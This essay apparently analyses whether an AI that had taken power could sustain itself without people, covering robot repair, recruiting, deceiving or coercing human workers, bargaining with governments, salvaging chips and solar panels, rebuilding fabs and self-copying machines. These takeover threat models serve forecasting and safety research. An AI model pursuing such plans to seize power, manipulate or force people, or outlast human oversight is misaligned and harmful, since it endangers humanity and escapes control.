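The present limit of 500,000 humanoids a year also caps the size of the fleet. If each robot lasts three years, the world could sustain at most 1.5 million. If each also used up a second full set of reducers in repairs, the world could sustain only half as many. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra suggested that an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, not all of them humanoid. A fleet of thirty million humanoids with three-year lives would need ten million replacements a year, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière call plausible for 2030.

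All these projections assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run everything. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots, though they expect such robots to speed up production eventually. Their study is about how fast people could supply AI with robots, so it doesn't show whether production could continue without people.

Assembling robots would take little of a robot fleet's time. The study estimates that factories making ten million humanoids a year would employ 40,000 to 120,000 people, or at most about 24 hours of labor per robot built. Agility's factory plans imply more, perhaps 170 hours. A robot running 20 hours a day for three years would work 21,900 hours, so even the higher figure is less than 1% of its working life. Running the factory's suppliers would take far more work and a much wider range of skills.

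### Bodies or brains?

Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds humanoids back. Cotra leans toward thinking that their minds are a bigger problem than their bodies, as with self-driving cars. If better AI could make existing bodies useful, companies could expand a product they already make, and the main question would be how many robots AI needs. She takes a similar view in her Planned Obsolescence forecast. She allows that today's hands might not be good enough.

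Lee worries more about durability, energy use and the cost of repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. If an elbow motor wore out every week and the robot had to go back to the factory, it wouldn't be worth using. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all of a person's abilities to at least 100 million affordable, easily repaired robots.

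Lee conceded that if AI needed only about a thousand bodies, it could get by with robots that broke down every week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. The size of the fleet shouldn't matter much for repairs. A robot that works 20 hours a day and breaks down weekly runs 140 hours between failures, so with eight-hour repairs *m* is about 0.06, whether there are a thousand robots or ten million. But replacing a thousand robots every week would take 52,000 a year, more than three times the number of humanoids made in 2025, and replacing ten million would take 520 million. A large fleet could therefore tolerate frequent breakdowns only if other robots could fix them.

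High costs wouldn't stop an AI once no people were left, but companies would have to build the robot fleet before then, and they have little reason to buy millions of robots that cost more than employees. Sankar estimates that a rented Digit matches the cost of warehouse labor only if it works about 330 hours a month, or roughly two shifts each workday, so the robot has to be reliable to be worth buying.

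Recent reports give Cotra some support. In *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), industry executives say that humanoids still struggle with tasks that require intuition or departing from programmed routines. Techstrong's *Bodies Brains LINKED* (2026) finds that companies are increasing production faster than they are proving that the robots can work on their own. Neely also describes a 24-hour trial of six AGIBOT humanoids working in a Shanghai convenience store. Two didn't finish, apparently for reasons other than broken parts. One couldn't stock shelves, and the other couldn't get past a full trash can and walked out of the store.

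But robots wear out less when they can't do much work. According to Life.ru's summary, about 60% of humanoids are used for collecting data, research or entertainment. If better software let them work two shifts a day, more of their motors and wrists might wear out. The problems at Figure and Tesla suggest that Lee is right to expect this.

In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, the roboticist Brooks (2025) gives a rule of thumb that would favor Lee. After a lab demonstration, he writes, a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each additional nine. For robot repair, 99.9% might be enough, since only one breakdown in a thousand would go unfixed. By this rule, robots could maintain one another about a decade after they first did so in a lab. Brooks's rule describes technologies developed by people, and much more capable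 AI might develop them faster. It would still need time to learn which parts wear out after five years, although engineers can shorten such tests by running parts harder than normal.

Better software can also make up for worse bodies. Denain and Rivière mention that the company Physical Intelligence has done very precise tasks with simple grippers. Lee agrees that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people fitted machines with bigger knobs. Robot repair suits this approach because one company can design both the robot that needs fixing and the one that fixes it.

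### Where robot upkeep fits among the tiers

Robots could start doing simple repairs on other robots at about the same time as they take over data-center upkeep. Swapping a forearm or a battery is a lot like swapping a server part, especially if the forearm has standard connectors and another robot can carry the broken robot to a workbench. Rebuilding the forearm would be harder, since it means finding the fault and replacing small gears, bearings and electronics. Making robot parts from scratch would depend on the last two tiers, because robots need chips, battery materials and rare-earth magnets.

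Without new parts, a robot fleet might wear out before the computers it maintains. If robots fail permanently at a constant rate and last three years on average, half will have failed after about two years. At the failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 training, half the GPUs would still work after 7.7 years.

An AI could prepare for this by storing spare robots. Suppose one data center, including its power supply, needs 100 robots at a time. A thousand robots would last it 30 years if the spares didn't deteriorate in storage, and manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Batteries and lubricants do deteriorate, so the AI would have to replace them or store more robots. Keeping a million robots working in mines, fabs and power plants would take ten million robots over the same 30 years, so an AI that depended on all four tiers would need a working robot industry within a few years of losing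 human help.

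## Could AI rely on recruited people instead of a closed loop?

An AI that had taken power could keep some people alive to do the work its robots couldn't. Cotra's test for self-sufficiency supposes that everyone dies, but Cotra acknowledges that AIs might get their infrastructure partly by manipulating or coercing people.

An AI that wanted to kill everyone would eventually have to do without people. Writing in Scientific American in 2025, Vermeer, a researcher at the think tank RAND, listed four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, including the ability to persuade people to help it and the ability to keep running after people were gone. An AI that only wanted power could keep relying on people. It would need enough workers in each tier to do what it couldn't do itself, whether it paid, deceived or forced them.

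How hard it would be for an AI to rely on recruited people depends on how many it needed and how much they had to know. Cotra expects a period when robots do much of the physical work, people still do odd jobs throughout AI production, and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace.

### Thousands or tens of millions?

Cotra thinks it matters a great deal for safety whether AI needs a million people or a thousand. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, she told Lee, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could play a large part in a takeover. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether it could fall that far.

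Cotra asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled people, wearing head cameras and earpieces so that AI could direct them, could sustain an AI population many years before robots could do it alone. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people, but that AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

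Cotra then explained that she meant thousands of people working alongside millions of robots, like the few workers who still pick things up and put them down in an almost fully automated factory. Lee still thought that was too few, though he didn't know whether it would take millions or hundreds of millions.

Lee was picturing a modern civilization with all its products and inputs, where the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world. The number of people needed then depends more on the number of sites than on the amount of work. Staffing one post around the clock takes 4.4 full-time workers, so 5,000 people could cover only about 1,100 posts. Keeping a mechanic, an electrician and a welder on duty at each of 10,000 mines, plants and factories would take 132,000 people.

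An AI could get closer to Cotra's figure by using fewer sites. It might manage with one quartz mine, and a traveling crew could look after several sites if the machines could wait a few days for repairs. But the supply chain would be more fragile, since an accident at the only quartz mine would cut off the supply of quartz.

Growth would push the number of people AI needs back up. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job, hire people for the rest, and then expand production. If robots did 99% of the work and output grew a hundredfold, AI would need as many people as before. An AI whose only goal was survival would not have to expand production.

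### A headcount from public data

Public employment figures give a very rough idea of how many people work in each tier today. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025) reports 501,000 workers in American data centers in 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026) counts twice as many direct jobs for the same year, so the total depends heavily on what counts as a data-center job. Both counts include data centers that have little to do with AI.

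An analyst cited in eWeek's *WSJ Debunks AI Data Centers Jobs Myth* says that data centers rarely need more than 100–200 workers once they open, although building one can take more than 1,000.

For power, Balkan Green Energy News' *IEA, Employment in the energy sector is growing twice as fast* reports that 22.6 million people worldwide worked in generating, transmitting, distributing or storing electricity in 2024. The table assigns 2% of these workers to data centers, on the assumption that data centers use 2% of the electricity.

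| Tier | People counted | Share assigned to data centers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center upkeep | 1.0 million in the US | 1.0 million | Every other country |
| Power | 22.6 million worldwide | 450,000 | Extra staff, if plants need a minimum crew |
| Chip fabrication | 135,000 at TSMC and ASML | 135,000 | Other chipmakers and thousands of suppliers |
| Mining and materials | 9,000 American mining jobs | 9,000 | Refineries, and nearly all the world's mines |

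These add up to about 1.6 million. Including the missing groups might bring the total to several million, still below Cotra's guess of tens of millions.

Her guess makes more sense as a count of the people whose sudden loss would stop today's AI. If 98% of power workers died tomorrow, the grid would fail, and the data centers would fail with it. But an AI that could choose which plants to keep running and cut off all other customers might need only the remaining 2%. It also wouldn't need workers in every tier at once. Power plants would fail within days or weeks without crews, but chips last for years, so the AI could leave the fabs idle at first and recruit their workers later.

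The mining figure comes from PwC's wider count of 4.5 million American jobs that data centers supported indirectly in 2024. PwC puts 56% of them in services and less than 9% in manufacturing, construction, utilities and mining combined. The count includes jobs that depend on workers' household spending, so some of these people cook meals or look after patients. An AI that relied on human workers would need people to do those jobs too.

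About 1.7 million of the 4.5 million jobs came from spending on capital such as new buildings and equipment. That number rose by 56% in a year, while direct employment barely changed. So an AI that stopped expanding could do without many of the people who now work for the industry.

### What an earpiece could teach

In AI-directed human labor, the AI provides the expertise and a person does the work. Google already uses a limited version in its data centers, where software identifies the faulty part and a technician follows a repair plan. In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo suggested that AI could coach unskilled people through construction work in the same way.

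Coaching could greatly increase the number of people worth recruiting, because an AI that could talk almost any healthy adult through an electrician's job wouldn't have to find electricians. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* reports that data centers need electricians, pipefitters, welders, and heating and cooling technicians, and that industry leaders increasingly consider labor as much of a constraint as chips and power. The IEA's *Energy employment has surged, but growing skills shortages threaten future momentum* (2025) warns of similar shortages in energy.

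But some of the skill in a trade is manual. Although an AI could tell a novice which bolt to loosen and check the result through a camera, it couldn't give the novice a welder's steady hand. A novice's mistakes can also be deadly, for example when a gas turbine is badly reassembled. The AI would also need to know the job, which is a problem wherever experienced workers haven't written down what they know.

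The jobs left over from automation would vary in how hard they are for people. Crawling under a floor to connect a fiber is hard for a robot but fairly easy for a person, so a recruit might need no training beyond instructions through an earpiece. Other jobs, such as finding out why a fab's yield has collapsed, are hard for people too.

Forethought's estimate of a tenfold rise in output combines better workers (2×), better-run firms (3×) and a guess that the number of manual workers would double. The figure for better workers is based on studies that found a firm's best workers to be 1.5–2 times as productive as the average, and on American laborers' pay, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour.

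Differences between people and firms today don't measure how workers' performance would change once AI starts guiding them. Pay also depends on where people live and how dangerous the job is. The first two factors may overlap, because top firms probably do well partly by hiring the best workers. Doubling the number of workers in the same factories, with the same machines, would probably less than double output.

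The tenfold figure also overstates how much guidance would reduce the number of people an AI needed. Its last factor, a doubling, comes from adding workers. Only the first two factors reduce the number of people needed for a given output, by at most sixfold together. The table assumes a starting point of 30 million people, in line with Cotra's guess, and keeps output constant.

| Share of the work that robots do | People needed without AI guidance | People needed with a sixfold gain |
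|---|---|---|
| None | 30 million | 5 million |
| 95% | 1.5 million | 250,000 |
| 99% | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| 99.9% | 30,000 | 5,000 |

If AI only guided human workers, it would still depend on millions of them. Cutting that number to the thousands Cotra describes would also require robots to do about 99.9% of the work, and by then AI could almost do without people.

### Would people take the job?

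Many people would work for an AI if it paid them. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* later put the number at almost 600,000. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) counted 303 active listings on February 20, which had drawn 50,953 applications. The median pay was $25.

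Semafor reports a much larger number, more than 11,000 job ads. The difference may come from how the site counts, since one listing can offer hundreds of places and the 303 listings offered 12,049 in total.

This is better evidence that people want the money than that AI can manage a workforce. Only about a third of the listings came through channels meant for software, and people can use those channels too. More than 90% of the tasks allowed remote work. The physical jobs that Semafor mentions include counting pigeons in Washington and delivering beer to a convention, which are much simpler than servicing a turbine.

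AI Impacts considers whether an AI could persuade or enslave the people whose skills it lacked until it had learned those skills itself. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because the AI would need all of these people to cooperate, and they are spread around the world and may have different ideologies. Persuading a smaller group in one place would be much easier.

If chip production had 20 steps, each supplied by a different group with an independent 90% chance of cooperating, the chance that all 20 would cooperate would be only 12%. With two possible suppliers for each step, the chance of completing every step would rise to 82%. But some steps have only one supplier. ASML, for example, is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

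The calculation assumes that each group deliberately chooses to help an AI, but people in ordinary jobs don't make that choice. Someone who builds transformers or drives an ore truck rarely knows who will use the product. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) recalls legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen's warning 40 years ago that a company could lose all its people without anyone noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. As long as the economy was working, an AI that controlled such a company could order from the 20 groups like any other customer.

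Wages wouldn't be much of an obstacle either. Paying fifty thousand people $100,000 each would cost $5 billion a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of building and equipping a single site, OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, at $32 billion.

An AI might also bargain with governments. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the researcher Carl Shulman about how AI could gain power. Shulman suggested that an AI could offer advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind, in return for workers and places to build robots or data centers. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman replied that each might fear a rival would accept first.

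Shulman compared this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Most of the people who overthrew the Aztec empire were the Aztecs' local enemies, who allied with a small Spanish force and later lost their own independence. The example shows that people will sometimes help a dangerous newcomer against a familiar enemy. It is less useful as evidence about chipmaking, which depends on the cooperation of specialists on three continents, whereas the Spanish needed soldiers and porters.

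When Patel asked whether complex supply chains would make an AI easy to disrupt, Shulman said they would help a little. They would constrain an AI if its hostility became obvious early, but would constrain it much less if people trusted it and kept building everything it needed.

### Food, order and force

Wages motivate people only while there is something to buy. If an AI wrecked the economy while taking over, it would have to provide its workers with food, water, medicine and some kind of order, or they would leave or die.

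Feeding a small workforce would be manageable. A person living mostly on grain needs roughly 260 kilograms a year, so 5,000 people would eat about 13,000 tons in ten years, which would fit in one cargo ship. Five million people would eat 1.3 million tons every year, and the AI would need farms, fertilizer and trucks to feed them. Supplying all of that would take more workers and machines, so an AI that needed millions of people would have to keep a large part of the ordinary economy going.

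Workers can also stop working, and a walkout at a power plant would hurt the AI much sooner than one at a fab. The AI might respond by forcing people to work. Rulers have often done this, including to people whose expertise they needed. Nazi Germany used forced laborers throughout its arms industry, and the Soviet Union had imprisoned engineers design aircraft.

Coercion works best, though, when an overseer can easily check the result, such as whether a prisoner has dug a trench. In a fab, a badly cleaned etching machine may go unnoticed until the chips fail their final tests months later. Small losses at each step multiply, so a few resentful technicians could ruin the fab's output. An AI could watch everyone more closely than any human overseer could, through the same cameras it used to guide them. But it would still have to know what good work looked like, and if it knew that much about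 every job, it would need the experts less.

### "They Will Need Us"

LessWrong readers debated a broader version of this question more than a decade ago, while looking for examples of the claim that AI would keep people alive because it would always need something from them. The examples were for a section of Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI. In one early example, Samuel Butler argued in 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce.

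Many of the suggestions had nothing to do with labor. One was that machines might be incapable of true creativity, and another was that a superintelligence might study people to learn how aliens could behave. A critic replied that such studies might take only a tiny share of the AI's resources and wouldn't guarantee anyone a long or pleasant life.

One reader suggested that AI might take over the natural world by using people, since people largely sustain themselves. Another objected that this assumed a weird situation, in which AIs could subjugate humanity but couldn't get work done more efficiently by building robots than by feeding people. That situation looks much less weird now, because if AI automates cognitive work years before physical work, as most of the forecasters expect, it could be far better than people at planning and persuasion while still having too few robots to do the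 physical work.

Reliance on recruited people probably wouldn't last. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that people would only slow a superintelligence down, even when it was building a power plant. Its evidence is that AI working alone often does better than AI working with a person at chess and medical diagnosis. Those are cognitive tasks, so they don't show that people's physical labor would be useless while robots were scarce. The argument would be much stronger once robots were plentiful.

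Cotra's thresholds put limits on that period. Before adequacy, an AI could not survive without some people. Between adequacy and supremacy, it could survive without them but would produce less. After supremacy, according to Planned Obsolescence, people would no longer be worth managing or feeding. Even before then, the AI would have a reason to keep only the workers it could use. As one LessWrong reader pointed out, an AI that needs people won't necessarily treat them well.

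## Could AI get by on salvaged hardware or a different technology?

An AI without people might not have to take over each tier as it exists today. It could run on equipment that people left behind while it slowly rebuilt industry, or it could invent machines so different that it no longer needed fabs and mines.

### Two robots and a solar panel

Steven Byrnes, who criticized AI Impacts for ignoring partial solutions, describes a salvage scenario in which everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and remotely controls two robots. Each time the robots find another chip and panel, they can start another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scavenged parts, and if one robot breaks, another repairs it.

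A critic expected such machines to stop working within weeks or months, and Byrnes asked what exactly would break. Solar panels can last 30 years. GPUs reportedly last for decades, and the AI would keep them clean and cool. Students have built $20,000 remote-controlled robots that are clumsy and have no fingers but can make coffee and cook a meal. Byrnes granted that the AI would need a long time to learn to run a chip supply chain, but said it would be in no hurry.

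The critic answered that power generators would fail and leave the AI without electricity within two weeks. Byrnes replied that his AI didn't use the grid. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but he thought a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries, wires and spare electronics. The critic had missed that the AI was off the grid, and conceded that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, painfully and slowly.

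That concession applies only to a world with no people left. The critic still thought the hard part of a takeover was automating enough of the economy beforehand, and that this would give people valuable time. An AI with two robots couldn't defend itself against one survivor with a hammer. Byrnes used the scenario to find out where he and the critic disagreed, without claiming it was realistic. He expects that a real AI would have many such sites, along with people it had hired, tricked or threatened.

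Besides the lack of opposition, the scenario assumes that a human-level AI needs very little hardware and that crude robots can build more robots.

### How little hardware?

The salvage argument depends most on how much hardware each AI would need. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes admits that if each robot needed 10,000 high-end GPUs to control it, the salvage story "basically falls apart." He thinks there is a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a top consumer GPU from 2022, could run a von Neumann-level AI at human speed. His estimate assumes that researchers already know how to build such an AI and have spent a few years making it efficient.

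His upper limit comes from the brain. It has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times a second. If each signal counts as one arithmetic operation, the brain performs

10¹⁴ × (0.1 to 1) × 1 = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second.

An RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10¹³ floating-point operations per second. Byrnes thinks even the top of the range is generous, because software could do what nerve cells do without simulating them.

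His memory estimate is shakier. He first guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which a 4090 could read through 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people who have memorized thousands of books. A 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so it couldn't hold that much, though Byrnes stands by his overall estimate.

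Byrnes's biggest doubt is that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain a lot of computation, and compensate with more chips. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also objected that the brain's operations are sparse and that GPUs run neural circuits very differently. The median forecast on Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 3,600 RTX 4090s, for an AI that Byrnes thinks would be much less capable than the one he describes.

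Current models fall between these estimates. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. In November it ranked first among models with downloadable weights on the Agent Arena leaderboard and thirteenth overall, according to the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). Even compressed, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 58 RTX 4090s. AMD has fitted Kimi K3, a model of the same size, onto eight of its data-center GPUs.

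Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its parameters at a time, and each of those takes two operations per token, or word fragment. A 4090 could therefore in principle produce about 400 tokens a second if the model fitted in its memory. A server with enough memory can work on many tasks at once, because all the tasks share the same parameters.

An AI like this would therefore have to start with a server or two instead of a single chip, and it would need more than one solar panel. Figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* imply about 670 watts for each Nvidia H100. Three eight-GPU H100 servers could hold Kimi K3.1 Pro and might draw 20 kilowatts in total. If the AI could tolerate slower work on the darkest days, Vernon's figures for Yuma imply that it would need about 175 large panels and the batteries of five or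 six electric cars. Two robots could find the panels at one solar farm and the batteries in a parking lot, but wiring everything together would be difficult.

### Robots built from scrap

Another participant in these discussions suspected that each generation of robots built from scrap would be less reliable and dexterous than the last, so the process would never get going.

Suppose, for illustration, that two robots can each build four others before wearing out, and that each robot in a new generation can build 20% fewer than each robot in the one before. The generations would grow from two robots to about 300 and then shrink, because each robot in the eighth generation would build, on average, fewer than one replacement. For their numbers to keep growing, the robots would have to learn to make good parts before the decline began.

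Starting with the thousands of factory-made robots that already exist would help. With that many, the AI could also survive an accident that would be fatal if it had only two. But the more robots the scenario needs, the further it moves from Byrnes's minimal case toward an economy that people had already automated.

### How many years would salvage buy?

Byrnes imagined finding hundreds of millions of GPUs in big data centers, which is far too high a number for AI chips. Nvidia said it had shipped four million Hopper and three million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, counting other designs and weighting each chip by its speed. The stock has grown since, and household gaming GPUs would add to it.

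The table assumes that the AI collects all of those 20 million chips and makes no new ones, and that 9% of the working chips fail each year, the rate from Meta's Llama 3 training. The last two columns show how long the AI could keep 10,000 or 100,000 human-level copies running. For comparison, TSMC has slightly fewer than 100,000 employees.

| Hardware for one human-level AI | Copies at the start | Years with at least 10,000 copies | Years with at least 100,000 copies |
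|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 (Byrnes) | 240 million | 112 | 86 |
| 24 H100s (enough to hold Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 830,000 | 49 | 24 |
| 300 H100s (Metaculus median) | 66,000 | 21 | Never enough |
| 10,000 H100s | 2,000 | Never enough | Never enough |

The second row assumes a model of that size would be capable enough, which nobody has shown. It also gives each copy its own 24 GPUs, although in practice many copies could share them.

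The result also depends heavily on the failure rate. At 24% a year, the low end of the IBM figures in *ReviveMoE*, the 49 years in the second row would shrink to 18. But the AI could also switch off and store the chips it didn't need. If half of the stored chips still worked after 30 years, the 49 years would become about 130. The stored chips would be an enormous reserve by ordinary standards, since Cui and colleagues project that operators of large clusters need only 5–20% more GPUs than they use to cover failures.

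The robots would have to reach the main data centers early, before fires and burst pipes ruined the chips.

### Would that be long enough to rebuild a fab?

Lee guessed that restarting abandoned fabs might take decades. The critic in Byrnes's exchange had earlier suggested that AIs might need 300 to 3,000 years to be able to keep producing robots if they hadn't automated the economy first, partly because they would have so little computing power. Neither estimate is based on a detailed study. For comparison, people took about 60 years to get from the first integrated circuits to Nvidia's A100, with a large economy supporting them but nobody to copy from.

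An AI would have the textbooks and working examples, but the fabs would be deteriorating while it learned. It might have about enough time to finish the job if each copy needed 24 H100s, but it would probably run out of chips first if each needed 300.

The salvage argument depends on Byrnes's hardware estimate, because if he is right, the AI would have much more time to build a fab and could use much worse chips. A mind that fits on a gaming GPU could run on several chips from an older production line, but one that needs hundreds of H100s would need thousands of older chips, so the AI would have to build a larger fab in less time.

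Byrnes also expects the AI to choose simpler methods than people do, such as electron-beam machines, which draw circuit patterns directly with a beam of electrons. These machines can draw finer detail than ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines and are far easier to build, but they are extremely slow, so Byrnes imagines millions of them filling warehouses that cover square kilometers.

A small AI population might need far fewer. The time to draw one layer on a wafer is

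*t* = *D* × *A* / *I*,

where *D* is the electric charge needed per unit of area, *A* is the area to expose, and *I* is the beam's current. With assumed values of 100 microcoulombs per square centimeter, half the area of a standard wafer and a current of 10 nanoamperes, one layer takes about 41 days. A site with 100,000 GPUs would need about 600 wafers a year to replace its processors. If each wafer had 20 layers that needed the beam, about 1,350 machines could do the work. Memory chips might raise that to 15,000.

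This would solve only the lithography problem. The AI would still need etching machines, pure gases and clean rooms, and it wouldn't be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense until it had all of them. Salvaging hardware only delays the need for the fab tier.

### Machines that copy themselves

A different technology might remove the tier altogether. Living things already build and repair themselves from common materials, using sunlight or food for energy. If an AI could design tiny machines that did the same and also did useful work, it might not need separate mines, refineries, factories and power plants.

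Cotra's post on self-sufficient AI suggests that after a long period of growth and new science, AIs might run inside microscopic machines that resemble bacteria and copy themselves within hours from elements such as carbon and oxygen. In a conversation with Lee, Cotra said that something like this could also come before anyone had built enough ordinary robots. Superintelligent AIs in a data center might direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop small, partly biological machines. This would reverse the order in Forethought's account, which usually puts nanotechnology after robot factories.

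Cotra says it is hard to be confident that this path is very unlikely, because nobody knows how quickly an AI far more intelligent than the best scientists could discover radically new technology. She doesn't claim that it is the most likely path. Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly such an AI could make these discoveries, and studying today's robots can't settle that disagreement.

Lee doesn't rule the path out either. He expects that enough smart AIs would eventually figure something out, but thinks it might take a different paradigm and decades of work. He compares the problem to flight. Airplanes outdo birds in some ways, yet engineers are nowhere near building a machine with a bird's energy efficiency and ability to land on a branch. The comparison shows how hard it is to match biology with metal and plastic, but it applies less well to Cotra's version, which would start from biology.

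Research would probably take nearly all the time, because growth could be fast. If one gram of machines doubled every five hours, it would reach a million tons after 40 doublings, or a little over eight days, provided that energy and materials kept up.

That research would depend on existing industry. Even an AI that thinks quickly would have to test a new material to learn how it behaves, and the tests need laboratories, instruments, purified chemicals and electricity. Byrnes's critic was willing to assume that technology could one day eliminate most supply chains, but expected that to take at least a year of real-world experiments. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Jacob Cannell goes further and rejects Yudkowsky's assumptions about an AI that quickly develops powerful nanotechnology and kills everyone within days or hours.

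The need for laboratories is a strong reason to doubt that an AI could skip industry from the start, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could develop the technology while the economy is running normally. Laboratories already exist, people would do the experiments for pay, and much of the work could look like ordinary medical or materials research. The AI would need people until the research succeeded, and perhaps not for long afterward.

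Self-copying machines might also solve only part of the problem. If they only collected energy and made materials, they could replace most of the power and mining tiers, but the AI would still need chips to run on. Byrnes argues that it must be possible to grow computers, because brains exist and grow from common materials. When a critic objected in another discussion that grown computers would take too long to train, Byrnes replied that they could still matter to an AI that had decades to rebuild.

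An AI with enough salvaged chips would have those decades, so it might finish the research before the chips ran out, even if Lee is right about how long the research would take. But it would have to work with whatever laboratory equipment and supplies people had left behind.

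## How long might the gaps between the tiers be?

Nobody appears to have published a forecast with a separate date for each tier. Forecasters have guessed when AI will be able to run all four, and economists have modeled how fast machines could multiply once they needed no workers. The gaps could last anywhere from a year or two to several decades, depending on who is right.

### Dated forecasts

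Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She meant that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI could probably survive and keep growing for centuries. In her conversation with Lee, she said she expects companies to automate physical work and software in parallel, and AI to become much more intelligent overall. Lee's median estimate for self-sufficient AI was 50 years. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance of it never arriving at 10–20%.

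Cotra's forecast makes most sense if the gaps are short. If each of the four tiers had an independent 50% chance of running without people by 2036, the chance that all four would do so is only about 6%. For a 50% chance of all four, each would need an 84% chance. But if one breakthrough in general-purpose robots would automate every tier, a 50% chance of that breakthrough would be enough, and the tiers would follow each other closely. Lee's numbers fit many separate obstacles.

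Cotra (2026) came closer to forecasting gaps in *Six milestones for AI automation*, published in Planned Obsolescence that April. She expected AI research to reach adequacy in the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year, which would be around 2031. If her ten-year forecast is also right, the slowest tier would reach adequacy about five years after that, though easier tiers might get there before 2031. The five-year gap is a rough estimate because "a couple of years" is vague and she made the two forecasts separately.

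The only date for part of a single tier comes from SEMI's 2025 survey of the chip industry, whose respondents expected, on average, that fab work would be automated by late 2033. Even if they are right, the fabs' suppliers might take longer to automate.

Surveys of economists cover robots in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to best match the world in 2030. Economists gave a 14% chance to the fastest scenario, in which robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people and can do every task in autonomous factories. They gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario, in which robots can navigate a home and do basic jobs.

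Each scenario combines robots with software, so none fits a future with highly capable AI but clumsy robots, which looks likely for a while. The moderate scenario includes coding tasks that would take a person five days. In July, Wiblin reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the best models often completed software tasks that take a professional 12 to 24 hours, and that this length was doubling every four months. At that pace, they would reach five eight-hour days by early 2027, years before the scenario's date, regardless of progress in robotics.

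### How fast could an automated economy grow?

Once AI can do a tier's work, it still needs enough machines to do that work everywhere. Binder estimates how quickly an automated economy could build them, using input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

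An invented economy with 160 machines and two industries shows how it works:

1. A hundred of the machines make new machines, one each per year. The other 60 generate the electricity that they use.
2. A tenth of all the machines wear out each year, so 16 of the 100 new ones are replacements.
3. The other 84 are additions. If the two industries share them in the same proportion as before, the whole economy grows at a rate of 84 / 160 = 0.525 a year and doubles in about 16 months.

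With hundreds of industries, the calculation has the same form. If *x* lists what each industry produces in a year, the economy can grow steadily at a rate *g* when

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*,

where *Ax* is what the industries use up, *Dx* is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and *Bx* is the equipment they hold. For the machines in the example, this is 100 = 0 + 16 + 160*g*. John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest *g* that a set of industries can sustain if they reinvest everything. The doubling time is then ln 2 / *g*.

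To model production without workers, Binder adds robots and computing to each industry's inputs. In the two-industry example, if robots added a tenth to the number of machines needed for the same output, growth would fall only from 0.525 to 0.47. This is why the price of robots affects his results less than one might expect. The table gives his main estimates for about 400 American industries, using production methods from 2017 except in the last row.

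| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Factories run their present hours | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Factories run as hard as in a national emergency (central case) | 0.79 | 10.6 months |
| Central case, with costlier mining and construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with part of the output going to consumers | 0.32 | 26 months |
| Production methods redesigned for cheap robot labor | 1–2 | 4–8 months |

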